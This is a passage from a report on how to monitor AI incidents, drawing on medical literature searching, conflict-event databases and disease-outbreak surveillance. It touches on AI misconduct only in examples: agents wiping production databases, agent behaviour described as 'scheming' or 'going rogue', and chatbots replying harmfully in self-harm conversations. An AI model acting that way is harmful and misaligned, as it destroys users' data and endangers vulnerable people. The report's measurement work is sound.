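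Human readers also miss things, which Adams and colleagues blamed on fatigue, error and details hidden deep in an article. In another comparison, handsearching missed 118 of 710 trials that MEDLINE found, possibly because the volunteer reader didn't know enough to recognise a trial. Someone skimming a laboratory's system card for incidents could miss them for the same reasons.

The time handsearching takes depends on where people read. Estimates range from six minutes to an hour per journal. One team went through 2,889 abstracts in journal supplements in under three hours and found an eligible trial about every minute, because the supplements held many trials that the database lacked. For AI incidents, the equivalent of these supplements might be the appendices of system cards or the dated updates at the bottom of old announcements.

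### What Cochrane advises now

Cochrane no longer expects every review to include handsearching. In its September 2024 guidance, it calls the method a useful addition to database searches and tells authors to ask a specialist whether it is worthwhile for their subject. Reviewers can start with the journals that produce the most results in a database search, but should also consider journals that the main databases don't index. *Searching for studies*, a guide for reviews in social policy and related fields, cites a more recent comparison in which handsearching had the best recall of several methods but was inefficient.

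Choosing journals by their past results can be circular. Cochrane notes that most journals known to contain many trials are in MEDLINE, but that this may only reflect where its volunteers looked first. An AI risk monitor has the same problem if it builds its source list from the outlets that appear most often in its own records, because those may be the ones its contributors already read.

Cochrane requires reviewers to search trial registers, where relevant, for unpublished trials. Researchers often register a trial before its results exist, so a register can reveal trials that never reached a journal. AI monitors can't copy this directly because nobody can register an incident before it happens.

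### Subject labels against keywords

Databases also attach subject labels to documents, so searchers don't have to guess an author's wording. MEDLINE introduced a label for randomized trials in 1991, and handsearching was especially valuable for articles published before then. The OECD's news monitor similarly retrieves stories tagged with AI concepts.

Cooper and colleagues discuss some trials that MEDLINE's indexers had not labelled as trials, even though their titles or abstracts described random allocation. A keyword search could have found these. Other trials had the reverse problem, because their abstracts never mentioned random allocation.

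Expert searchers use both subject headings and words in the text. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Boolean query about rabies vaccines. Boolean queries join terms with AND, OR and NOT, and this one matches articles that have either the right subject heading or the right words in the title or abstract. A news monitor could similarly accept stories that have either an AI tag or a phrase such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". That would recover some stories that the tagging software missed, but it would also bring in more irrelevant ones.

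### Forty-three people, 149 words

The results of a keyword search depend heavily on who chooses the words. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), King, Lam and Roberts tested this on 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates at a selective college. They described to participants a set of 10,000 Twitter posts that contained the word "healthcare" and dated from around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare. Participants could look at a sample of the posts before listing keywords that would pick out the ones about Obamacare and leave out the rest. The researchers then repeated the exercise with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings.

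The median participant listed eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombings, and no two people wrote the same list. Together they produced 149 different words for Obamacare, 66 percent of which were each listed by only one person. For the bombings, the figure was 59 percent.

Nearly all the words were sensible, and most participants would have recognised "copay" or "scotus" (an abbreviation for the US Supreme Court) as relevant but hadn't thought of them. King and colleagues connect this to a well-supported finding in psychology that people who have just seen several items from a set find it harder to recall the others. A team that begins by circulating a list of search terms may therefore make it harder for its members to think of more.

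The choice of keywords also changed how positive or negative the collected posts were. King and colleagues used each person's list to collect posts about the bombings, then scored each post by rating its words −1, 0 or +1 and adding up the ratings. Depending on the list, the average post was strongly negative, slightly negative or fairly positive. A list with words such as "explosion" and "victim" tends to collect posts about the attack itself, while "#bostonstrong" collects expressions of solidarity.

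Two AI monitors could disagree in the same way. If one searches for "rogue AI" and the other for "agent bug", the first will collect more alarming stories. Their ratings of the average severity of agent incidents may then differ mainly because of their search terms.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for news articles. A Twitter post is so short that one missing keyword can exclude it, while a long article about an AI incident is likely to contain several words on anyone's list. The participants also weren't professional searchers, although Adams and colleagues' results suggest that even a skilled searcher can miss half of what there is to find.

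### Using a classifier's mistakes to find keywords

People are better at recognising words than recalling them. Someone looking for posts about AI agents that destroy data, for example, might think only of the word "deleted". King and colleagues therefore had software suggest search words and a person choose among them.

1. The user defines a reference set of documents that are almost certainly relevant, and a larger search set that probably contains more of them. Here the reference set is posts with "AI agent" and "deleted". The search set is posts with "agent" but not "deleted".
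2. The software trains one or more classifiers to tell the two sets apart. They might learn that reference posts often mention backups and databases. In their own test, King and colleagues hid the words that defined the sets, so that the classifiers had to use the rest of the text.
3. The classifiers go through the search set, and the software collects the posts that they mistake for reference posts. These form the target set. One might read "our AI agent wiped the production database and there was no backup".
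4. The software finds every reasonably common word in the search set and works out whether it appears in a larger share of the target posts or of the other posts. This gives two lists, which it ranks by how well each word separates the two groups.
5. The user picks good words from the first list, can exclude words from the second, and runs the process again.

The ranking uses this score, up to a constant:

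score = B(a + 1, b + 1) × B(c + 1, d + 1)

Here a and b are the numbers of target posts and other posts that contain the word, and c and d are the numbers of each that don't. B is the beta function. For whole numbers x and y, B(x + 1, y + 1) = x! y! / (x + y + 1)!.

For example, a tiny search set might contain 10 target posts and 10 others. If "wiped" appears in six target posts and one other post, its score is 1/56 × 1/10,010, or about 1 in 561,000. If "update" appears in five target posts and four others, its score is 1/1,260 × 1/5,544, or about 1 in 7 million. "Wiped" scores about 12 times as high, so it ranks well above "update" on the list.

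The user might end up with the query "agent AND (deleted OR wiped OR overwrote) NOT estate", in which "NOT estate" removes posts about estate agents. Exclusions need care because they can also remove relevant posts, such as one about an AI agent that wiped an estate agency's records.

To test the method, King and colleagues mixed 4,291 posts about the Boston bombings with 9,892 posts about Boston from just before the attack. They ran the software once, without human help. Its top words for the bombings included "fbi", "arrest" and "prayforboston", and its words for other posts were mostly about sport. It wrongly put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the list for other posts. Its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words the participants had produced in total, and much better precision.

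Finding search words for AI incidents would be harder because relevant items are rarer. In that test, about 30 percent of the search set was relevant. When King and colleagues reduced the share to 1 percent, precision fell sharply after the first few suggested words. The OECD's monitor turns only about 1 percent of its AI news clusters into entries, so a monitor that used this method on general AI news could expect a few good suggestions followed by many poor ones. A narrower search set, such as posts about agents, should help.

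The method also can't find words outside the search set. In this example, the software never processes a post that says "Claude wiped my drive" without the word "agent".

In *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues tested PubReMiner, a tool that suggests search terms by counting words, across several medical reviews. The tool may save time, but its results were inconsistent, varied a lot from user to user, and were generally worse than those of conventional methods.

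### Search queries written by language models

Asking an LLM to write the whole query is now the obvious alternative. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues had ten models write queries for finished medical reviews and compared them with the queries human searchers had written. The table shows average results on the larger of the study's two test sets, using the prompt with the highest recall for each model.

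| Query writer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human searchers | 84% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 65% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 51% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 14% |

Human searchers accept many irrelevant results so that they miss as little as possible. The models wrote narrower queries, which look better to anyone who checks only the returned results.

GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5, partly because of a mistake that several other models also made. In an example about rabies vaccines, their queries required each article to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis", apparently because the models treated the purpose of the search as part of its subject. An LLM's query for AI incidents could similarly require the phrase "AI incident", which most journalists don't use.

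Giving the models a known relevant study to start from helped a lot. On the smaller test set, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one query per known study and joined the queries with OR. Recall reached 74 percent, slightly above the human searchers' 72 percent, but precision fell from 3.4 percent to 0.02 percent, or about one relevant article in 5,000. A monitor could use such a query only if a cheap model screened the results.

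These experiments were also hard to repeat. The first large study, from 2023, reported recall of about 50 percent for ChatGPT's best prompt. *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024) could not reproduce many of that study's results, and its own best recall on the same test set was 15 percent. Wang and colleagues traced most of the difference to queries with faulty syntax, such as an unclosed bracket. The original team had replaced these queries, while the later team ran them and got no results. A monitor that lets an LLM rewrite its query every week also needs to check the new queries for faulty syntax and replace any that are broken.

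All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer work is more encouraging. *AutoBool* (2026), from the same research group, trains a model specifically to write queries. The model's queries are nearly as effective as expert ones and retrieve 10 to 16 times fewer documents. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser and El-Hajj Fuleihan (2026) have a model split the question into concepts, list synonyms for each and only then write the query. Average recall was 90 percent on part of one test set. Recall is easy to raise by retrieving more documents, so a monitor should also measure precision before it adopts either approach.

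Some people ask a chatbot for everything on a topic instead of writing a search query. Paris, Kleinig and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for ophthalmic literature retrieval*, tested this approach against five finished reviews about eye conditions. ChatGPT 5.2's Deep Research mode had the highest average recall, at 41 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, at 16 percent. The answers were mostly accurate, with almost no invented references. The length of Deep Research's lists had little relation to how much relevant literature existed.

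| Studies in the review | Studies Deep Research returned |
|---|---|
| 54 | 13 |
| 27 | 12 |
| 19 | 11 |
| 19 | 3 |
| 17 | 11 |

A monitor that asks for all of this week's AI incidents could have the same problem. If answers tend to stop at about 12 incidents, the weekly count will stay near 12 even when the true number doubles. Splitting the question by country or type of harm should help.

A chatbot may still find things that people miss. Paris and colleagues' chatbots didn't, but ChatGPT-5 did in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of heart research. It found 25 of the 59 articles in human-written reviews, plus 34 that the reviews didn't include. Experts rated 12 of those 34 as relevant, and seven of the 34 were key references. But seven of the articles that ChatGPT-5 missed were also key references, so it is better to use a chatbot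 alongside a conventional search than in place of one.

### Letting a model read the whole index

Cheap models also let researchers drop most of the keywords. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative*, searched PubMed, a medical database, for the word "diabetes" and took all 6,377 matching records from September 2024. Two of the researchers identified 210 randomized trials in these records by hand. The team compared Cochrane's standard query with GPT-4o-mini, which read every title and abstract.

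| | Records selected | Trials found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's query | 2,197 | 209 of 210 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,080 | 210 of 210 | 19.4% |

The one trial that the query missed used the abbreviation "RCT" instead of the required word beginning with "random". Reading an abstract cost about $0.0005, so the model could have read all 179,000 records that PubMed added that month for about $90.

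Cochrane's query found 99.5 percent of the trials in Tran and colleagues' study but only 80 percent in the older comparisons. Some of that gap may come from better abstracts and a newer version of the query. But Tran and colleagues counted only trials that were already in PubMed, while the older comparisons included reports that the databases lacked. An AI monitor could likewise report 99 percent recall within its news index and still miss most incidents because the index lacks them. Readers need to know which events a monitor counted to interpret its recall figure.

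Rerunning a query can give different results in medical databases too. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two people reran published searches from 10 medical reviews. For about half of the searches, the number of records differed from the original by more than 10 percent. The two people's results differed from each other by that much in 14 of 45 cases.

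### Risks that have no settled name

Medical searchers have an advantage over AI monitors because researchers nearly always describe randomized trials as randomized. Journalists and users describe AI incidents less consistently. One writer may call an agent's behaviour "scheming", another "going rogue" and a third "a bug". Tran and colleagues call finding trials a relatively simple task and want tests in fields where terms are still changing. For a review of "just-in-time" health interventions, they had to search very broadly because disciplines had different names for the same idea.

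Names can also change during an event. People who followed the Boston bombings through the hashtag #BostonBombings missed part of the conversation when locals switched to #BostonStrong. An AI risk monitor with a fixed query could record a decline in some harm when people have only started calling it something else.

King and colleagues' method can find some of these new names. They tried it on Chinese social media posts about a political scandal in 2012, when users were inventing terms to get past censors. Starting from one known abbreviation, the method found others, including "hwd" for the murdered British businessman Neil Heywood. But the researchers already knew about the scandal, while someone who doesn't know that a new kind of AI harm exists has no reference set to start from.

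Following references avoids the naming problem, because one document can cite another without using the same words. Cooper and colleagues list this as an advantage of citation searching in fields without consistent terms. But the yield varies widely. One team screened 4,529 citations and found 76 relevant studies, while another screened 4,161 and found one. AI monitors can follow links between news stories in the same way, but this works only when reports refer to each other, so it will miss isolated local stories.

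Better test data may come from computer science. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) contains 1,212 reviews with their original queries and the studies they refer to. Query writers can use it to practise on a field whose vocabulary is closer to AI research. But it covers academic papers, so a query that does well on it could still fail on newspaper reports of accidents.

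AI monitors can repeat the handsearching experiment with their own sources. A monitor could choose ten outlets from its index, have two people read everything those outlets publish for two weeks and list the AI incidents, then check how many of them its usual query found. If the readers find 30 incidents and the query finds 18 of them, its recall on those outlets is about 60 percent, give or take roughly 18 percentage points. The monitor could also use the 12 missed stories to identify words to add to the query. Some of the ten outlets should be small or publish in other languages, because database searches for trials did worst on sources like these.

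## Conflict and disease outbreak monitoring: false trends and early warning

The experiments on medical databases and keywords measured what a search misses at one point in time. People who monitor wars and disease outbreaks collect events from the news for years, so they also have to deal with changes in their sources. They were working on this problem long before AI risk monitoring existed, and they have found that sources suited to measuring a trend often work poorly for early warning.

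### Conflict events coded by people and by software

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) records political violence and demonstrations worldwide. Its researchers review thousands of sources in dozens of languages every week and code the events themselves. According to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023), each country has its own source list. Researchers start with the main local news outlets, then add outlets from neighbouring countries, reports by aid and human rights groups, and social media accounts they have vetted. Local partner organisations also supply data, some anonymously for their safety.

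ACLED will use a biased source if it proves reliable in a particular place. For example, it uses Telegram reports about Islamic State in Iraq but not in Burkina Faso, where the group has a limited presence. It also argues that more sources don't necessarily make data more reliable. International newspapers tend to overlook small clashes in remote areas, so ten more of them would mostly miss the same clashes. Similarly, an AI monitor that lacks local news would gain little from ten more technology news sites.

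GDELT, one of Sentinel's news sources, and ICEWS, which the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained, use software instead of human coders. The software goes through huge news collections sentence by sentence and records who did what to whom. For example, it codes a sentence about the US Secretary of State complaining about Russia's support for Syria's president as "US government, disapprove, Russian government". This is fast and cheap, but a single sentence often isn't enough to tell whether a protest happened yesterday or ten years ago.

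*Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) tested both systems' records of protests against one that people had coded by hand from Latin American and international newswires. If the systems measure the same thing, their counts should rise and fall together, even if one is always higher than another.

| Sources compared | Average correlation across Latin America |
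|---|---|
| GDELT and the hand-coded record | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and the hand-coded record | 0.229 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | 0.317 |

A correlation of 1 means two series move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. At 0.222, one series accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Agreement improved when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day. It was also better for countries that the Western press often covers, such as Brazil, and during big waves of protest, such as Venezuela's in early 2014, though people can usually notice waves that big without a database.

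The researchers also checked whether GDELT's protest records described real protests. Of 431,549 records, 344,481 had a working link to an article. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932, and a classifier judged that only 49.5 percent of those were about actual protests. Overall, they report, 21 percent of the working links led to a true protest. (The published counts give about 16 percent, so the 21 percent may use a different base.)

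ICEWS did better than GDELT. About 80 percent of its keyword-filtered records were about protests. The comparable figure for GDELT is 49.5 percent, not 21 percent. Fewer than 20 percent of ICEWS records were duplicates. Neither system was designed to remove duplicates, and some analysts used repeated reports as a sign that an event was important. The study is ten years old, so its error rates may not apply to GDELT today.

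GDELT had added many sources over the years without fully documenting the changes, which made a spike in its data hard to interpret. ICEWS had kept a fairly consistent set of sources for nearly 25 years, yet it matched the hand-coded record hardly any better than GDELT did. Stable sources remove one cause of false trends, but they don't fix misclassification or poor coverage.

### How five new sources create a false trend

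Suppose 150 AI incidents happen every month and a monitor's 20 sources report 50 of them. In April the monitor adds five local newspapers, which report another 25.

| | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Incidents in the original 20 sources | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Further incidents in the five new sources | 25, unread | 25, unread | 25 | 25 |
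| Published count | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |

The published count rises by 50 percent although nothing in the world has changed. As with the Kosovo cluster in the AI Incident Database, every new record is correct, so checking the records won't reveal the problem.

Adding the newspapers one at a time would be even more misleading. If each brought in five incidents and the monitor added one newspaper a month, the count would rise by five a month, from 50 to 75. An analyst might question a sudden jump, but this would look like steady growth.

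Losing a source can create a false decline. ProMED, a service in which experts have shared and checked outbreak reports since 1994, moved to paid subscriptions in 2025. Its new content then stopped reaching EIOS, the World Health Organization's monitoring system, according to the EIOS newsletter (2025). Anyone who counts outbreak reports in that system could mistake the effect of the paywall for a decline in disease. ACLED also faces declining access to sources, rising costs and tighter funding, according to Hart in the *Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*.

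### Coding new sources backwards in time

ACLED (2023) calls such a jump an "artificial spike" and prevents it by back-coding. Before publishing anything from an important new source, researchers go through the source's archive and code the older events too. In the example, they would find the 25 unread incidents in each of February and March, and the count would be 75 in all four months.

ACLED does this in two stages. Researchers first code the source back to 2018 and publish the results, so that users don't have to wait years for data on current events. They later continue back to the start of ACLED's coverage, or to the start of the source if that is more recent. Until they finish, the artificial jump remains in the data but moves to the beginning of 2018, where it can distort a comparison of 2016 with 2019.

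Back-coding takes a lot of work, and more with every month of delay. In the meantime, the current data lack events that only the new source reports.

Some sources have no archive to code, such as a news outlet that starts up because a political crisis has made the existing ones unreliable. ACLED includes such outlets and accepts the artificial spike, since ignoring them would also bias the data. AI monitors have the same problem with Anthropic's regular reports on model behaviour, which the company announced only in September 2026.

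Even a long archive may be incomplete. If a fifth of the new sources' older stories had disappeared from the web, back-coding would find 20 extra incidents in February and March instead of 25. The count would then rise from 70 to 75 in April, a false increase of 7 percent. Back-coding also can't correct for changes at a source, such as a newspaper hiring its first AI reporter.

ACLED warns that no single variable, such as the number of sources, can statistically correct for changes in its sources. One good local source may replace three national ones, which improves coverage while reducing the number of sources. ACLED also sometimes adds a source because violence is increasing and the source covers it well, so adjusting for the new source could remove part of a real rise.

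ACLED also drops sources that have been unproductive for a long time and adds equivalent sources where this leaves gaps. Its managers track how often researchers cite each source, which can reveal that a researcher has skipped one. AI risk monitors could easily use the same check to catch broken scrapers.

### How reporting can create a false relationship

Uneven reporting can also make two things look related when they are not. A 2013 study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach used news-based data and found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage. Phones may help armed groups organise, but they also help witnesses tell journalists about an attack.

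Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks a year. One has phone coverage, and the news reports 60 of its attacks. The other has no phone coverage, and the news reports 30. A researcher who relies on the news will conclude that attacks are twice as common where phones work. If the news reported 45 attacks in each district, both counts would be too low, but the comparison would be right. The first comparison is wrong because the chance of missing an attack depends on phone coverage, the factor being studied.

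Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested for reporting bias in Afghanistan, where military records covered almost all insurgent attacks. He identified which of these attacks the international news had reported, and found that phone coverage made an attack more likely to be reported. When he used only the reported attacks, phone coverage seemed to increase violence. When he used the full military records, he found no effect, according to his 2015 summary of the work. The article's abstract is more cautious and attributes the apparent effect only partly to reporting.

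Few researchers have military records, so Weidmann also devised a test that needs only news data. Journalists will report an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has phone coverage, but without coverage they may never hear about a minor one. If reporting explains the link between phones and violence, the link should be weaker for deadlier attacks, and it was in the African data. This is good evidence of reporting bias but not proof, because phones could also help groups carry out small attacks more than large ones.

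AI researchers could also easily mistake more reporting for more incidents. Countries where more people use AI probably have more AI incidents, but they may also have more journalists who write about AI. A law requiring companies to publish their incidents would raise the number of recorded incidents even more, and a careless analyst might conclude that the law had made AI more dangerous. Checking whether fatal incidents had risen as fast as minor ones would help, though many countries would have too few fatal incidents for a clear answer.

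News reports also get details wrong. Writing for the political science website Good Authority, Weidmann describes a comparison of 1,077 lethal events in Afghanistan that appeared in both military and news-based data for 2008 and 2009. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 kilometres of the true location, and the errors were larger in sparsely populated areas. Casualty figures agreed in about half of the cases, but the news-based figures were not generally too high or too low. Errors like these may largely cancel out in a total, but they are a bigger problem for deduplication, because software that requires places and casualty figures to match would miss many duplicates.

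### How well outbreak monitors give early warning

Outbreak monitors search news sites, official websites and online forums for signs of disease, often before a laboratory has confirmed anything. In moderated systems, human analysts select, sort or translate the reports, while in automated systems software does most of this.

Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*, tested seven systems of both kinds on H5N1 bird flu in March 2010. Countries must report this disease to the World Health Organization (WHO) or the World Organisation for Animal Health, so the researchers had an official list of 29 events, 14 in people and 15 in animals. A system got credit for an event only if it found it before the official report.

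The researchers searched all seven systems retrospectively for each known event. They also examined what six of the systems had collected during the month, to get closer to what an analyst would have seen at the time.

| | Individual systems | All systems pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Events found in the retrospective search | 38–72% | 93% |
| Events found in the month's signals | 31–38% | 72% |
| Precision of the month's signals | 3–24% | 3% |
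| Average lead over the official report | 2.2–7.8 days | 10.2 days |

Combining the systems helped because they missed different events. In the retrospective search, only two of the 29 events appeared in all seven systems, and six each appeared in only one.

The pooled precision is very low partly because the researchers counted duplicates and late reports as errors, so fewer than 97 percent of the signals were false. Software that merged duplicates would improve the figure. The second test left out one system and any detections from before March, which helps explain the drop from 93 to 72 percent. Some of the drop may also reflect how hard it is to spot an event among hundreds of irrelevant signals without knowing what to look for.

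The second evaluation covered 86 disease events that France's public health institute had verified and published in its weekly bulletin in 2010. In *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (2014), Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues calculated how many of these events each of six systems had detected before they appeared in the bulletin. They then repeated the calculation, excluding detections that a system had taken from another of the six.

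| System | Type | Found early | Found early and independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | Moderated | 71% | 70% |
| GPHIN | Moderated | 72% | 72% |
| ProMED | Moderated | 72% | 71% |
| BioCaster | Automated | 73% | 43% |
| HealthMap | Mostly automated | 85% | 50% |
| MedISys | Automated | 78% | 51% |

The automated systems did at least as well as the moderated ones until the researchers removed signals taken from other systems in the study. These made up 39 percent of the automated systems' early signals and 1 percent of the moderated systems'. The moderated systems then found 53 percent more events early and independently, after adjustment for language, region and disease. This may slightly understate the automated systems' performance, because the researchers recorded only each system's first signal for an event, and some systems may have found the same event through another source a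 little later.

Five systems with the same report may therefore all rely on one human reader. Similarly, the MIT AI Incident Tracker labels incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it can't independently confirm that any of them happened.

Together the six systems found 84 of the 86 events before the bulletin. That figure probably overestimates their recall, because the French institute used systems like these to find outbreaks. An outbreak that all of them missed was therefore less likely to get into the bulletin. The H5N1 test has less of this problem because governments have to report cases officially, although they don't always do so.

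### How the WHO combines sources today

The WHO's main tool for monitoring public information is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which dates from 2017. According to WHO's *Collaboration* page, it processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of online sources and categorises them using keyword rules in several languages. By the end of 2025, 120 countries were using it, and WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* also lists 30 organisations and networks as users. The WHO is also working on transcribing radio broadcasts to cover vulnerable areas that online news doesn't cover well.

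EIOS is only one of several channels. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes dedicated email accounts that receive alerts and field reports from partners, and a shared warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people. Governments also notify the WHO directly. Analysts compare each possible signal with other reports and past trends, then discard it, watch it for up to a week or two, or ask national authorities to verify it.

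Such a wide search is practical because the rumours it finds can be verified. A rumour on an obscure website can be worth following up if somebody in the country can check it, and the WHO has staff in 147 countries, territories and areas. Few AI monitors have a comparable network. They can email a laboratory about a rumoured incident, but the laboratory doesn't have to answer.

EIOS users can save a set of filters, called a board, to narrow what they read. A board that filters by source is in effect a fixed source list inside a very large index. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared two boards at Germany's Robert Koch Institute over two weeks in July 2023. One had 56 sources that the institute's staff already used, and the other had more than 1,000.

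The larger board found slightly more, and slightly earlier, but it contained 35,546 articles to the smaller board's 1,138, or about 31 times as many (the paper gives 35). At ten seconds per headline, the small board would take about 20 minutes per working day to scan and the large one about ten hours. The institute kept its short list and added other channels, which supplied four of the 20 signals it reported in those two weeks. Two weeks is too short to show how often the larger board would catch something important that the smaller one missed.

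South Korea's disease control agency searched much more widely. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency identified 425 events in 99,945 articles from June to October 2023. It identified eight of these events before the WHO officially listed them, on average 20 days earlier. Whether eight early warnings justify screening almost 100,000 articles depends on what the agency could do with the extra time.

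EIOS is a poor basis for long-term counts. It lost ProMED and, in 2025, gained new categories, including one for carbon monoxide poisoning. In October 2025 the WHO officially launched a new version with additional data sources and AI features, and the old one was due to close by the end of the year (EIOS, 2025). These changes may well make the system better at finding outbreaks, but they make monthly article counts that span them hard to interpret.

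### Why trends need stable sources and warnings need wide ones

A new source affects warnings and trends differently because they depend on different calculations. A warning depends on the earliest report of an event:

warning date = earliest report date in any source

A trend depends on how many events the sources report in each period:

count = number of different events that at least one source reports

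Adding a source can make the warning date earlier and the count higher, but it can't make the date later or the count lower. The five newspapers in the example would therefore improve warnings but distort the trend from the month they were added. The first formula assumes that somebody notices the earliest report, so it fails when a monitor collects more than its staff can read.

Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, show that warnings based on the volume of reports can miss outbreaks or come late. They tested whether increases in reports about flu in HealthMap and EIOS matched the epidemics in laboratory data from 24 countries. The report counts detected 175 of the 238 outbreaks (74 percent), but detected only 22 of the 238 (9 percent) within two weeks of the start. In 15 countries, outbreaks were typically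 more than half over before the EIOS count revealed them.

This was a hard test, because flu comes back every year and journalists have little reason to write about the first cases, whereas a single case of bird flu in a new country is news at once. HealthMap also collected few reports from 12 of the 24 countries, and it did not filter for news in those 12 countries' official languages. The study therefore shows only that counting outbreak monitors' reports is a poor way to get early warning, not that the monitors are bad at it. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks*, a recent systematic review, similarly concludes that such systems work best for early awareness and produce many false alerts.

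Some AI harms, like seasonal flu, get less coverage as they become routine. A monitor could give good warning of the first voice-clone scam in a country, but its count could still level off while scams keep increasing.

A team that wants both warnings and trends can use a new source for warnings immediately and add it to the trend data later. For example, a team could have started checking the website of Irregular, the security-testing company, as soon as Anthropic named the company, but left any incidents found there out of the monthly count until someone had coded the older posts.

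For early warning, the most useful sources to add are unlike the ones a monitor already has. Court filings or a local newspaper in another language will probably contribute more than a fifth technology site. For measuring a trend, 20 outlets that have stayed on the list for three years can be more useful than 200 that change every month, even if the 20 report only a third of all incidents. But the trend is reliable only if that share stays about the same, and keeping the list unchanged is not enough alone to confirm that it has.

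## Correcting for source bias after collection

An analyst who has only a monitor's output can't change which sources it covered, but can still try to correct for what it missed. One approach is to estimate harm and exposure from other data and treat the monitor's count as a minimum. Another is to compare two monitors and use their overlap to estimate how many events both missed.

### A question narrow enough to answer

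Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst starts by writing a monitoring question with four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it in

"Are self-driving cars getting more dangerous?" then becomes "How many crashes with injury or property damage do these cars have per million miles driven on US public roads in a calendar year?" The analyst uses the best evidence available to estimate harm and exposure for two periods.

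| Tier | Basis of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source measures it directly | Crash reports that US law requires from operators of self-driving cars |
| 2 | The analyst combines several partial sources | Total miles those cars drove, from industry figures |
| 3 | Experts give a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors |
| 4 | None, so the analyst abstains | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

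Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use. The two trends, in exposure and in harm per use, then determine the category.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable". The confidence of the whole result is that of its weakest estimate.

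For self-driving cars, crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.5 in 2025, so the category is "mitigating". Recorded crashes rose from 537 to 1,021, but the distance driven rose faster, from roughly 57 million miles to 187 million.

Three of the five worked cases can't be classified: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Mengesha and colleagues point out that deliberate harms are especially difficult for their method because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failures go unreported, which leaves no good measure of exposure.

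### Chatbots and self-harm, with the numbers

The main case is the one behind the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. Exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No public source counts how many of these get a harmful reply, so Mengesha and colleagues multiplied three estimates:

harmful conversations = weekly US users × share who have such conversations × share of bad replies

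They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share of bad replies at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

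| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Harm rose because three times as many people were having these conversations, even though each conversation was much less likely to go wrong. The category is again "mitigating", but with less confidence than for self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues judged that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by 1.5. A simulation with those margins gave "mitigating" a weight of 59 percent, "unclassifiable" 32 percent and "escalating" 10 percent.

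The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI measured the rate of bad replies on "challenging" conversations and the calculation applies that rate to all conversations. If the true rate was a tenth as high in both years, harm would still have risen by a factor of 1.7, from 240,000 to 400,000.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, whose share of users fell from around 80 to 60 percent over the two years. But even if rivals had 40 percent of conversations throughout 2025 and stayed at 60 percent bad replies all year, harm per conversation would be about 44 percent (0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 60), still well below 60. The fall in harm per use therefore looks fairly robust, provided OpenAI's own test results are sound.

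The rise in total harm is easier to misread. The yearly total rose in 2025, but applying the same formula to December 2025 alone gives about 126,000 harmful conversations (243 million × 0.15 percent × 4.3 weeks × 8 percent), compared with an average of 200,000 a month in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. Shorter periods would help where the data allow them.

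### When stable biases cancel

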